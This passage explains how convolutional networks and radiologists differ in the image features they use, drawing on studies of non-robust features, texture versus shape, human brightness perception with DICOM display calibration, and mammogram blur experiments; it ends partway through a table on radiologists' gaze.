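Developers have more control over the images. Most use augmentation, which means randomly altering training images, for example by cropping, flipping or blurring them, while keeping the labels. This makes some features less useful for predicting the label. Suppose an alteration replaced the scanner pattern with a random one in half the images. The pattern would agree with the label in 72.5 per cent of images instead of 95, and its best weight would drop from 2.94 to 0.97. The lesion sign, with a weight of 2.20, would then outweigh the pattern whenever the two disagreed.

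This works only if the alteration affects the pattern, which is hard to arrange for a pattern nobody has noticed. The alteration can also do harm, because blurring that removes scanner noise may also remove the fine texture of a lung disease.

Adding an equal number of images from a hospital where the pattern is random would also reduce the agreement to 72.5 per cent. But if the network can tell from other details which hospital an image came from, it can still rely on the pattern for the first hospital and ignore it for the second. Adding more images from the first hospital alone would leave the agreement at 95 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about everyday photographs. If cows nearly always stand on grass, a larger collection contains more cows on grass, and the grass predicts the label just as well.

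### Training on labels that look wrong

The scanner pattern is an invented example, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found evidence that real photographs contain predictive patterns that people overlook. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, concerns adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people hardly notice but that make a network give a wrong answer. They proposed that these changes often affect features that do predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated adversarial examples as a flaw in the networks.

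They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled to have a mean of zero. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is also robust if this remains true after the most damaging change δ from a permitted set of small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

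A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. An ordinary loss does not distinguish between the two kinds.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They assigned each training photograph a new class. In one version they drew it at random. In another they followed a fixed rule, under which, for example, every dog might become a cat.
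3. They changed the pixels of each photograph, within a tight limit, to make the network assign it to the new class.
4. They replaced the original label with the new class. A person would still see a dog, now labelled "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

With random classes, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for ordinary training. The objects visible to people in the training images were almost unrelated to the labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the slight changes.

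The fixed rule gave a lower accuracy, 43.7 per cent, but the result is more striking because each kind of visible object always had the same wrong label in training. A network that had learned from the visible objects would have called every dog in the test a cat and scored close to zero. On a subset of ImageNet the accuracies were 87.9 per cent with random classes and 64.4 per cent with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6 per cent after ordinary training.

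Different network designs also seem to learn some of the same patterns. The researchers trained five designs on photographs altered to fool a ResNet50. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also the ones that, when trained normally, were most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the ResNet50.

The network might instead have learned from the visible features, if the alterations shifted them slightly towards the new class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in the version with random classes and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage is a less plausible explanation for the result with the fixed rule, where the visible features still pointed strongly to the wrong answer.

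Preetum Nakkiran showed that the theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. He constructed some from which a new network could not learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist. Their experiment works if only some of the alterations carry useful information, and the test accuracy shows that some did.

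Their description of the features as incomprehensible to humans is harder to defend. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw. And a change too small to notice does not prove that the feature it affects is invisible. The same pattern may be much stronger in an unaltered photograph, where a person could perhaps see it if told where to look. Some of the features could therefore be visible to people but unused. Their experiment does establish that a network can learn to classify normal images from patterns that play no part in how people label them, though the photographs showed everyday things rather than disease.

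### Texture, shape and colour

In the same year, Robert Geirhos and other colleagues gave a simpler account of how networks and people differ. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People tended to identify the object by its shape, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to go by texture. For years, many researchers took it as established that such networks have a built-in bias towards texture.

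Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the blended images had texture across the background as well as on the object, and that the texture often carried colours and pieces of outline. Participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, a network's choice between two conflicting cues doesn't show how much it depends on either one in a normal image.

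Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To break up the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

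| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Disrupting local shape lowered the basic ResNet50's accuracy far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

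The comparison between shape and texture is less secure than the table suggests, because the alterations weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which can lower accuracy by themselves. The basic ResNet50 kept only 54 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers drew the lines of an 8 by 8 grid over intact photographs, and 7 per cent when they shuffled the squares of that grid. They acknowledge that their methods can't isolate shape or texture completely.

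Comparisons within a single column avoid the problem of unequal strength, because people and networks were tested on the same altered images. The two ResNet50s have the same architecture, but the one trained for longer, with more varied augmentation and other refinements, kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was disrupted. So a good part of what looked like a property of convolutional networks came from how researchers trained them. Training doesn't explain everything, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24 per cent despite a modern training procedure. CLIP, a transformer that learned from 400 million images paired with text, came closest to matching people.

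The researchers then trained ResNet50 from random weights on several kinds of images. It depended most on local shape when trained on everyday photographs, and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. Most of the difference presumably came from the images and their labels, since the network's design was the same and the training was similar.

The medical tests used five sets from MedMNIST, a public collection of standardised medical images: tissue slides, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. Removing colour reduced accuracy substantially for most of them, and the paper bases its claim that medical networks emphasise colour on this result. The claim doesn't apply to chest X-rays, CT scans or MRI scans, which are already grey. Reducing texture lowered accuracy moderately for tissue slides and blood cells, and little for skin lesions and retinas. The retinal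 network classified only 57.5 per cent of its validation images correctly even before they were altered, so its results are weaker evidence of what an accurate network would use.

Pretraining on ImageNet had little effect on the overall results, but it made the blood-cell network more sensitive to disrupted shapes and the tissue-slide network more sensitive to lost texture.

Dermatologists and pathologists use colour too, so a network's dependence on it isn't evidence of a shortcut. But Burgert and colleagues tested people only on everyday photographs, and their medical results don't show whether a network responds to the redness of a lesion, as a dermatologist might, or to a tint from the camera.

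## Which differences in brightness can a person see, and which can a network use?

A doctor looks at light from a screen, while a network receives the numbers stored in the file. Whether the doctor notices a difference between two greys depends on how bright they are, how large the pattern is and what surrounds it. For the network, any difference between two numbers can change the result of a convolution. However, displays can stretch small differences until the doctor can see them easily, and human vision also combines faint signals from many points.

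### Weber's law and the logarithm

In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference people notice between two weights is roughly proportional to the weight itself. Much the same is true of light. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* gives the rule as

$$\text{JND} = k \cdot I$$

where I is the intensity, k is a constant and JND stands for just-noticeable difference. If k is 1 per cent, a patch with a brightness of 100 has to change by 1 before anyone notices, and a patch with a brightness of 300 has to change by 3.

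Gustav Fechner took this to mean that perceived brightness follows the logarithm of the intensity. If every just-noticeable step adds the same amount to the sensation, the number of steps between two intensities is

$$N \approx \frac{1}{k} \ln\frac{I_2}{I_1}$$

Going from 10 to 20 therefore takes as many steps as going from 100 to 200.

Engineers measure the brightness of a screen as luminance, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). *Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges* (Sund, 2022) cites a recommended range of 1 to 350 cd/m² for displays used in diagnosis. With k at 1 per cent, Weber's law gives 586 steps in that range, and a more detailed model of vision gives 582. The totals are close, but the steps fall at different luminances. The model's values come from a formula in DICOM's *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2026), part of the international standard for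 medical images. Here is the size of one step at four luminances, calculated from that formula.

| Luminance (cd/m²) | Just-noticeable change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.75% |
| 350 | 0.68% |

Under Weber's law all four percentages would be equal. They are close at the bright end, but in the darkest parts of a screen a person needs a relative change more than three times as large to notice it.

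Weber's law fails in dim light partly because light arrives as separate photons, whose number fluctuates at random by about the square root of the average. The fluctuation is about 1 per cent for an average of 10,000 photons, but 10 per cent for an average of 100. The JND then grows with the square root of the intensity, which is called the de Vries–Rose law. *Fundamental Properties of Medical Image Perception* (Pizer and ter Haar Romeny, 1991) places screens and light boxes mostly in the range where Weber's law applies, with their darkest levels beginning to enter the square-root region. Weber's law also weakens in very bright light. In *castleCSF*, a model that Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted to measurements from 18 studies, sensitivity starts to fall above about 1,000 cd/m², especially for coarse patterns.

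The eye also adjusts to the overall brightness of a scene. Over time it can adapt to a brightness range of more than ten billion to one, but at any moment it distinguishes greys well only near the level to which it has adapted. Sund, Båth and colleagues (2007), in *A comparison between 8-bit and 10-bit luminance resolution*, measured this with faint test patterns. Observers adapted to 20 cd/m² needed a contrast of 0.75 JND to detect a pattern at that luminance, and about 1.1 JND when the pattern was much darker or much brighter. Tisdall, Damberg and colleagues (2008), in *Comparing Signal Detection Between Novel High-Luminance HDR and Standard Medical LCD Displays*, warn that viewers adapted to the bright areas of a display with a very wide luminance range may miss contrast in the dark ones.

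### Coarse and fine patterns

Visibility also depends on spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit into one degree of the field of view. At arm's length, a degree covers about a centimetre of screen. People are most sensitive to grey stripes at around 1 to 2 cycles per degree, according to *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, and less sensitive to finer or coarser ones. Very fine stripes blur together in the eye. Very coarse stripes give the nerve cells that compare neighbouring points little difference to respond to. A gradual brightening across the whole chest can therefore be harder to notice than a rib with the same contrast.

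Sund's 2022 experiment shows roughly how much this matters on a medical display. Ten observers looked at small patches of faint stripes and said whether the stripes were vertical or horizontal. A mosaic of squares in random greys surrounded each patch, to imitate the varied brightness of an X-ray. The threshold was the contrast at which an observer answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. For stripes four pixels wide (4 cycles per degree at the viewing distance of 39 cm), it was about 0.5 JND. One pattern near this threshold alternated between 31.21 and 31.35 cd/m², a difference of less than half a per cent.

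For stripes one pixel wide, the threshold was almost ten times higher. Sund suspects that some light from the thin bright lines spilled into the dark ones, which would have made the real contrast lower than intended, so the eye may not account for the whole increase. On a typical display with 256 greys, one grey level is about 2.1 JNDs, so one-pixel stripes that differ by a single grey level would have less than half the contrast these observers needed. A convolutional filter a few pixels wide could detect them easily.

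Whether a doctor can see a pattern depends on the magnification as well as on the pattern. If the doctor enlarges the image four times, the same stripes become four pixels wide, and their contrast of 2.1 JNDs is about four times the threshold for seeing them.

### What a medical display can show

DICOM defines a just-noticeable difference (JND) as the smallest luminance difference that the average observer can perceive in a given target under given viewing conditions. The target is a square two degrees wide, filled with smooth stripes at 4 cycles per degree, on a plain background of the same average luminance. The model starts at 0.05 cd/m² and goes up one JND at a time, calculating each JND at the new level, until it reaches 4,000 cd/m². This range contains 1,023 JNDs and runs from the darkest useful level of an old cathode-ray monitor to beyond the brightest light box for mammograms.

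The standard then uses this scale to set the brightness of each grey. If the display accepts N-bit values p, and its darkest and brightest levels have the positions j<sub>min</sub> and j<sub>max</sub> on the JND scale, then the position for p is

$$j(p) = j_{\min} + \frac{p}{2^N - 1}\,(j_{\max} - j_{\min})$$

and the display shows the luminance that belongs to that position. Equal steps in the number produce equal steps on the scale of visibility. On an 8-bit display running from 1 to 350 cd/m², the middle grey has a luminance of about 41 cd/m², not 175. The step from grey 0 to grey 1 adds about 0.06 cd/m² and the step from 254 to 255 about 5.4 cd/m². The last step adds roughly a hundred times as much light as the first, but both cover about 2.3 JNDs.

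A 12-bit image has 4,096 possible values, so if the display shows the whole range at once, each of its 582 just-noticeable differences (JNDs) covers about seven neighbouring values. Consumer displays generally offer 256 greys, while medical monitors with up to 4,096 were already on sale when *Monitor displays in radiology* appeared in 2009. The extra greys make the steps smoother, but a one-value difference is still too small to see.

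*Seeing or believing in hyperplexed spatial proteomics via antibodies* cites two very different published figures for the number of greys people can distinguish, about 870 and about 30. Part of the difference probably comes from how the greys were shown. The higher counts resemble the JND scale, which adds up tiny steps measured one at a time with the eye adapted to each. Recognising separate greys scattered over a picture is much harder. On a scale of 256 greys, the smallest visible difference is 3 levels against a middle grey, 6 against white and 20 against black, according to a formula based on experiments with observers and quoted in *Human visual perception-based grayscale contrast enhancement with adaptive window settings*. The 582 JNDs of a good display are best read as an upper estimate of the greys a doctor might distinguish, not as the number visible in one look at a chest X-ray.

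### Changing the window

Radiologists rarely view the whole range of a CT scan at once. They choose a window, a range of values that the software spreads over all the available greys. With a lower limit a and a width W, a CT value v becomes the grey

$$g = 255 \times \frac{v - a}{W}$$

rounded to a whole number. Values below the window become black and values above it white. The software does this before it applies the display function.

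A window for the lungs is often 1,500 Hounsfield units wide, for example from −1350 to 150. If it is displayed in 256 greys, each grey covers about 6 units. The brain needs a much narrower window, because its white and grey matter have typical values of 25 and 40, only 15 units apart. The table gives the difference between the two tissues at three settings, on a display with 582 JNDs.

| Window | Units per grey step | Difference in grey steps | Difference in JNDs |
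|---|---|---|---|
| Full range, 4,096 units | 16 | about 1 | 2 |
| Lung, 1,500 units | 5.9 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Brain, 80 units | 0.31 | 48 | 109 |

The brain window makes a barely visible difference obvious. It also turns the air in the sinuses solid black and the skull solid white, so the doctor has to switch windows to examine them. Sixteen windows of 256 values each would cover a full 12-bit scan, with every stored value at least 2 JNDs from its neighbours. In principle, then, a doctor can make any difference between two stored values visible.

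The brightness differences a network can use depend largely on how its developers prepare the images. If they save CT slices as 8-bit pictures with the lung window, the network never receives differences smaller than about 6 Hounsfield units, or any detail inside bone. A radiologist with the original file can recover both.

Windowing cannot separate a faint pattern from noise, because it stretches both equally. If random noise shifts each pixel by about ten units, a real difference of one unit between two pixels remains hidden at every setting. An observer or a program has to combine many pixels to detect such a difference.

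### Adding up ten thousand pixels

Suppose a disease raises the grey level of a region by 0.5 on average, every pixel has noise with a standard deviation of 10, and half the patients are ill. The shift in a single pixel is a twentieth of the standard deviation of the noise. Someone who judged a patient ill whenever that pixel was above the midpoint between the healthy and ill averages would be right 51 per cent of the time.

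Averaging n independent pixels divides the noise by the square root of n. If δ is the shift and σ the noise in one pixel, the shift measured in standard errors is

$$d = \frac{\delta \sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

A region of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000, so d = 0.5 × 100 / 10 = 5. The same midpoint rule, applied to the region's average, is right 99.4 per cent of the time.

Convolutional networks are well suited to computing this sum, because their filters can pass brightness from layer to layer to the final step, which averages the feature maps. Storing the image in whole grey levels has little effect on the average shift, even though the shift is only half a level. Noise scatters the pixels over many levels, and the shift moves some of them up to the next level, so the average still rises by about 0.5.

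Real images are less obliging, because their pixels are not independent. Suppose that the noise in every pair of pixels has a correlation of just 0.01. The noise in the average then hardly shrinks after the first few hundred pixels, and d falls from 5 to 0.5. Patients also differ from one another. If the region's average brightness varies between healthy people with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, because of their build or the exposure of the X-ray, then

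$$d = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2/n + \tau^2}}$$

where τ is that variation. With τ = 5, d is only 0.1, and adding more pixels cannot raise it.

But this limit doesn't apply to every pattern. Suppose the disease brightens half the pixels by 0.5 and darkens the other half by 0.5, in fixed positions. Subtracting the average of the darkened half from that of the brightened half cancels the patient's overall brightness and leaves a shift of 1. The noise in this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, so d is 5 again.

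| Situation | d | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.05 | 51% |
| 10,000 independent pixels | 5 | 99.4% |
| Correlation of 0.01 between pixels | 0.5 | 60% |
| Patients vary by 5 grey levels | 0.1 | 52% |
| Patients vary, half the pixels brighter and half darker | 5 | 99.4% |

The last pattern would also survive if the developers subtracted each image's average brightness before training, which would erase a uniform shift completely.

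Vision researchers have a general recipe for the best possible sum. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* gives the weights of an ideal observer, a mathematical procedure that makes the best use of the image, as

$$w = \Sigma^{-1} s$$

Here s is the pattern to be detected, and Σ describes how much each pixel varies and how the pixels vary together. The formula gives little weight to combinations of pixels that vary a lot for other reasons, such as differences in overall brightness between patients, and more weight to combinations that are usually steady. It holds for a known pattern in noise with a bell-shaped distribution.

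A network is not given s or Σ, so it has to learn useful weights from labelled images. For the pattern of brighter and darker pixels, one simple method is to use the average difference between training images of ill and healthy patients as the weights. If we ignore variation between patients, 500 training images would give about 89 per cent correct answers on new images, and 10,000 would give about 99 per cent. This calculation assumes that the pattern falls on the same pixels in every patient, which is not the case because anatomy varies. A convolutional network is better suited to a texture that can occur anywhere, because it applies the same filter at every position.

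### How well people add up faint signals

People also combine information from many pixels, so it would be unfair to compare a network that combines 10,000 pixels with a person who looks at one. Pizer and ter Haar Romeny report that people detect patterns almost as efficiently as an ideal observer in fairly simple images with a little uncorrelated noise. Larger patterns are also easier to see, but Ashraf and colleagues describe a critical area beyond which extra size doesn't help. This area is smaller for finer patterns. A person is therefore poorly equipped to combine the signal from a faint, fine texture spread over both lungs.

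The way the brain combines signals also matters. To match an ideal observer, it would have to add the responses from neighbouring points in proportion. *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* simulates a system that instead uses only the strongest response. That system's efficiency drops steeply as the number of points grows. People in the paper's experiments came close to the ideal, so human vision does not simply pick the strongest response.

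People do worse with the noise found in CT. Reconstruction makes the noise in nearby pixels correlated, and viewers can mistake the resulting blobs for real structures. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* tested people on three features representative of malignant lung lesions. People's efficiency was between 10 and 40 per cent, where an ideal observer would score 100. They fell short largely because they gave too little weight to the coarse parts of the image, where this kind of noise is weakest. People therefore miss a good deal of usable information, though a network would still have to learn to extract it.

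A uniform shift of brightness is also hard for a person to see because there is no edge to look at. Half a grey level is about one JND on the 8-bit display described earlier, so a person might just see it as a sharp-edged square on a plain background. But the disease in the example changes the whole region, and the healthy version belongs to another patient, so no edge separates the two. Human vision registers changes from place to place and largely discards the absolute level, and Pizer and ter Haar Romeny call it a "completely untrustworthy measurer of luminance". A network can compare the region's average directly with a cut-off learned from thousands of other patients.

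### Changes too small to notice

Slight alterations to an image affect medical networks much as they affected the networks that Ilyas and colleagues tested on everyday photographs. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson and colleagues (2019) describe a network that classified a photograph of a harmless mole correctly, but classified it as malignant after a change to the pixels that left the photograph looking the same. They got similar results with chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

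A network can respond to very faint changes in brightness because it adds up their effects across the whole image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. If these numbers change at random, the effects on a weighted sum of them mostly cancel. If every change pushes the sum in the same direction, the effects add up. For weights of equal size, the second kind of change has nearly 400 times the effect of the first, even though each number changes by the same amount. Real networks are more complex than a single weighted sum, but the comparison shows why a network can be unaffected by ordinary noise and still respond to a much fainter pattern.

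These experiments show that a network's answer can depend on differences a doctor would overlook. They are weaker evidence about ordinary scans, because they used alterations designed for a particular network, which a scanner is very unlikely to produce by chance. A wrong answer on an altered image also doesn't show which features led the network to the right answer on the original.

Researchers often call a change to an image "imperceptible" because they have limited how far each pixel may change, without testing whether people can see the result. By Sund's thresholds, a change of one grey level would be visible as coarse stripes on a smooth background but not as stripes one pixel wide. A radiologist who enlarged the image or narrowed the window might notice a change that nobody noticed at the normal setting.

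### Does logarithmic vision explain the difference?

According to Weber's law, the eye compresses differences in brightness, particularly in bright areas. This does not fully explain the mismatch between what doctors and networks see, even if the network receives the original numbers and misses nothing, because it leaves out what happens to an image before anyone looks at it.

A calibrated display already corrects for the eye's response. The standard display function uses larger steps of luminance for bright greys because the eye needs them, so equal differences in the displayed numbers are about equally visible in dark and bright areas. The correction is only approximate. According to DICOM, no single function can achieve this for every size of detail at once, and in Sund's experiment fine stripes were hardest to see in the dark parts of the display with the lowest black level. Calibration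 still seems to help in practice, as *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* cites studies in which observers performed better with it. An ordinary office monitor may lack this correction, so the eye's response could hide more differences in brightness there.

The numbers themselves are often logarithms. X-rays weaken exponentially as they pass through tissue. If I₀ is the intensity that enters and I the intensity that comes out after a thickness t of tissue with absorption μ, then

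$$I = I_0 e^{-\mu t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{I_0}{I} = \mu t$$

With μ at 0.2 per centimetre, an extra centimetre of tissue reduces an intensity of 1,000 to 819 and an intensity of 100 to 82. The intensities fall by 181 and 18, but their logarithms both fall by 0.2. Digital X-ray systems commonly take the logarithm for this reason, and CT scanners do so before they reconstruct a slice. A network trained on the processed files therefore also receives compressed values.

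A logarithm preserves information because different intensities have different logarithms. The early layers of a network can approximate or reverse such a smooth curve. A person can't see a difference in brightness below a certain threshold, where it is too small compared with the noise in the eye and brain. The shape of the curve determines where on the grey scale this threshold is highest. A radiologist can bring a difference above the threshold almost anywhere on that scale by narrowing the window.

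Many networks receive less detailed images than doctors do, which is the biggest problem for the explanation that networks use finer greys. The public version of the Boston X-rays, for instance, lacks detail that a radiologist at the hospital could still find in the originals. If a network finds a pattern in the reduced version that the radiologist misses in the original, finer greys cannot be the reason. Even when a network does receive the finer greys, they may add little, as Wollek and colleagues found when they compared 8-bit and 12-bit images.

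Weber's law therefore explains some missed detail, mainly in dark areas and on poorly calibrated screens. Patterns that stay hidden on a good display may be better explained by other limits of the eye, which sees fine texture poorly, combines only some of the information across large areas and is bad at judging absolute brightness. Researchers could test whether doctors can see a particular feature by giving them the network's own 8-bit images, letting them enlarge the images and adjust their brightness and contrast freely, and training them with the correct labels. If the doctors learned to recognise the feature, that would show it had been visible but unused.

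## Do networks and radiologists rely on the same features when they read the same scan?

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues had ten radiologists and five networks read the same mammograms (X-rays of the breast). They removed the high-frequency component, the part of an image that changes over short distances, such as fine texture and sharp edges, and tested whether the answers got worse. Burgert and colleagues later ran a similar test with everyday photographs.

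### Reading blurred mammograms

The researchers took 720 screening exams from a collection at New York University. The exams covered 1,440 breasts, of which 62 contained cancer. For each breast, the radiologists said whether they saw a malignant lesion, and the networks gave a probability. The five networks shared a design called GMIC, which zooms in on parts of an image, as radiologists do.

To blur an image, the researchers treated it as a sum of patterns that repeat over different distances and weakened those that repeat over short ones. If a pattern repeats D times per millimetre of breast, the filter keeps this fraction of its contrast:

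$$M = \exp\left(\frac{-D^2}{2D_0^2}\right)$$

The number D<sub>0</sub> sets how severe the blur is. If it is 1 per millimetre, a pattern that repeats every 2 millimetres keeps 88 per cent of its contrast, one that repeats every millimetre keeps 61 per cent, and one that repeats every half millimetre keeps 14 per cent. The researchers expressed severity as a wavelength, 1/D<sub>0</sub>, and used eight wavelengths from 0.17 to 4 millimetres, plus the unblurred image.

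A radiologist who had already seen an exam might remember it, so each radiologist read each exam once, at a randomly chosen level of blur. The networks scored every exam at all nine levels. Directly comparing the radiologists' answers at different levels would therefore mix the effect of blur with differences between exams and between readers. To separate them, the researchers used a statistical model in which the answer ŷ is "malignant" with a probability that depends on four terms:

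$$\hat{y} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g})\big)$$

Here b is the starting level for lesion type g, μ allows for how suspicious breast n looks, ν allows for how readily reader r suspects cancer, and γ is the effect of blur level s on that type of lesion. The function σ turns the sum of these terms into a probability. If b, μ and ν add up to 1, the probability is 73 per cent with no blur effect and 50 per cent with a blur effect of −1.

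A negative γ means that blur makes readers less likely to call a breast malignant. But readers could become less likely to call any breast malignant and still distinguish cancers from the rest. So the researchers also simulated answers from the fitted model and measured the difference between answers for malignant and other cases on a scale from 0 to 1. If readers called 80 per cent of cancers and 10 per cent of other breasts malignant, the difference would be 0.7. The researchers compared each group only with its own results on sharp images.

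### Calcium specks and soft-tissue lesions

Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, so blur removes much of what makes them visible. Blur made both the radiologists and the networks less confident about them and worse at telling malignant cases from the rest. The radiologists got worse at this under mild blur and then levelled off, while the networks held steady at first and got worse under severe blur. Makino and colleagues don't think this is enough to conclude that the two used different features.

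Soft-tissue lesions include masses, areas denser in one breast than the other, and places where the tissue looks pulled out of shape. Blurring the images made the networks less confident about these lesions and worse at telling them apart, but had almost no effect on the radiologists. The networks therefore relied on detail that the radiologists did not need.

This difference disappeared when the researchers pooled the two types of lesion. Some invented figures show how that can happen. Suppose there are 25 cancers of each type, and both groups find 20 of each in the sharp images. The table shows how many they find after blurring.

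| | Microcalcifications | Soft-tissue lesions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Networks | 14 | 14 | 28 |

Both totals fall from 40 to 28, so blur seems to affect the two groups equally. Makino and colleagues describe their own result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. A study that reports only one overall figure for each group could miss such a difference.

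### Detail that was visible and dispensable

The detail in this result was mostly unused by radiologists rather than invisible to them, because most of the blur was strong enough to notice. Makino and colleagues cite research in which radiologists could see simulated blur from 0.4 millimetres of movement, and five of the eight levels in their own study were above that figure. Leaving out the three milder levels did not change their conclusions.

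The comparison with that threshold is approximate, because the threshold refers to a distance moved and the study's levels refer to a wavelength. It is also easier to notice that an image is blurred than to see every pattern the blur removed, so some of the patterns the networks used may still have been too faint for the eye.

The networks might also have done badly only because blurred images were new to them. To check this, the researchers trained more networks on images with the same blur as the test images. Blur still harmed performance on microcalcifications, especially at the severe levels, so the missing detail must have contained information the networks needed. But for soft-tissue lesions, these networks separated the cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. The coarser parts of those images therefore contained enough information for networks to learn to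 use, but networks trained with fine detail available came to depend on it anyway.

This second result limits what we can conclude from the first. The drop in performance shows that fine detail affected the networks' scores, but not that the networks had learned to treat it as a sign of cancer. A filter that responds to the overall shape of a mass may respond less strongly when the edges are soft because it was not trained on soft edges. Radiologists have seen many blurred pictures and may be able to allow for the blur.

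Makino and colleagues write that their main conclusions hold whichever set of networks they compare with the radiologists. That seems too strong for soft-tissue lesions, where blur hardly changed how well the retrained networks separated the cases or how well the radiologists performed. The difference they found is between radiologists and networks trained in the ordinary way.

### Outside the suspicious regions

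In a second experiment, seven radiologists read 120 of the exams without blur. Whenever they judged a breast malignant, they drew up to three boxes on each view, each about 250 by 250 pixels, around the most suspicious areas. The researchers then blurred only the inside of the boxes, only the outside, or the whole image, and tested the networks trained on sharp images.

For soft-tissue lesions, blurring the area outside the boxes reduced the networks' separation about as much as blurring everything, while blurring the inside had a smaller effect. For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the boxes reduced separation about as much as mild blur everywhere, which suggests that the networks were using the same specks as the radiologists. Under severe blur, the area outside the boxes mattered as well.

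Makino and colleagues conclude that the fine detail the networks used for soft-tissue lesions lay mostly outside the regions radiologists found suspicious. The difference in area blurred may explain part of this result. Three boxes marking suspicious regions cover at most 187,500 pixels of an image that typically has several million, so blurring everything outside them alters far more of the image. If the networks' predictions changed because the blur was unfamiliar, more blur would have changed them more, wherever the evidence of cancer lay. Blurring boxes of the same size in unsuspicious areas would have helped to test this.

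In an earlier version of the paper, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) called the soft-tissue detail "spurious" and proposed that networks rely on the borders of lesions while radiologists rely more on their bright interiors. The 2022 version makes neither claim. The border hypothesis fits the second experiment poorly, because a box drawn around a lesion would normally include at least part of its border. The soft-tissue detail is also not necessarily spurious, since detail that radiologists can do without may still be related to the disease.

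Radiologists may also use parts of the image that they don't mark. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues very briefly showed 23 radiologists a set of mammograms, some of them earlier scans of women whose cancer was found only at a later screening. Experts can tell normal from abnormal mammograms better than chance after half a second, even when the image contains no obvious lesion. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found the same ability with unlimited viewing time, while untrained people did no better than chance with either brief or unlimited viewing.

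*Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* suggests that the signal comes from the texture of the whole breast. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* supports this with computer measurements of texture. Networks and radiologists may therefore both use information spread across the breast, which a radiologist can't mark when asked to draw three boxes. But blur affected them very differently, so it is unclear whether they use the same information.

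### What thirty cancers can establish

The reader study contained only 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions. Ten radiologists each read every lesion once, at one of nine levels of blur, giving about 33 readings per level. If the radiologists' true detection rate were 80 per cent, the rate observed in 33 readings would typically be off by about 7 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a modest loss of accuracy among the radiologists, though probably not a large one that persisted over several levels.

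The networks produced 150 scores per level, but all for the same 30 cancers. A second network design, which processes several views together and doesn't zoom in, gave similar results, so a quirk of GMIC is unlikely to explain them. But both designs learned from the same collection of images, and mammograms from other hospitals might give a different result.

### Eye movements and heatmaps

In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues compared network heatmaps with recordings of where radiologists looked on 91 chest X-rays, each read by five radiologists. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which combines a network's last feature maps according to their influence on its output. They averaged the heatmaps across 14 labels because a radiologist searches for every kind of abnormality. They tested an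 ordinary network and one with attention gates, extra steps that give some parts of the image more weight.

The table shows how closely each map correlated with the radiologists' gaze. Radiologists tend to look at the same parts of any chest, so the corrected score subtracts the map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays.

| Map compared with the gaze | Correlation | Corrected score |
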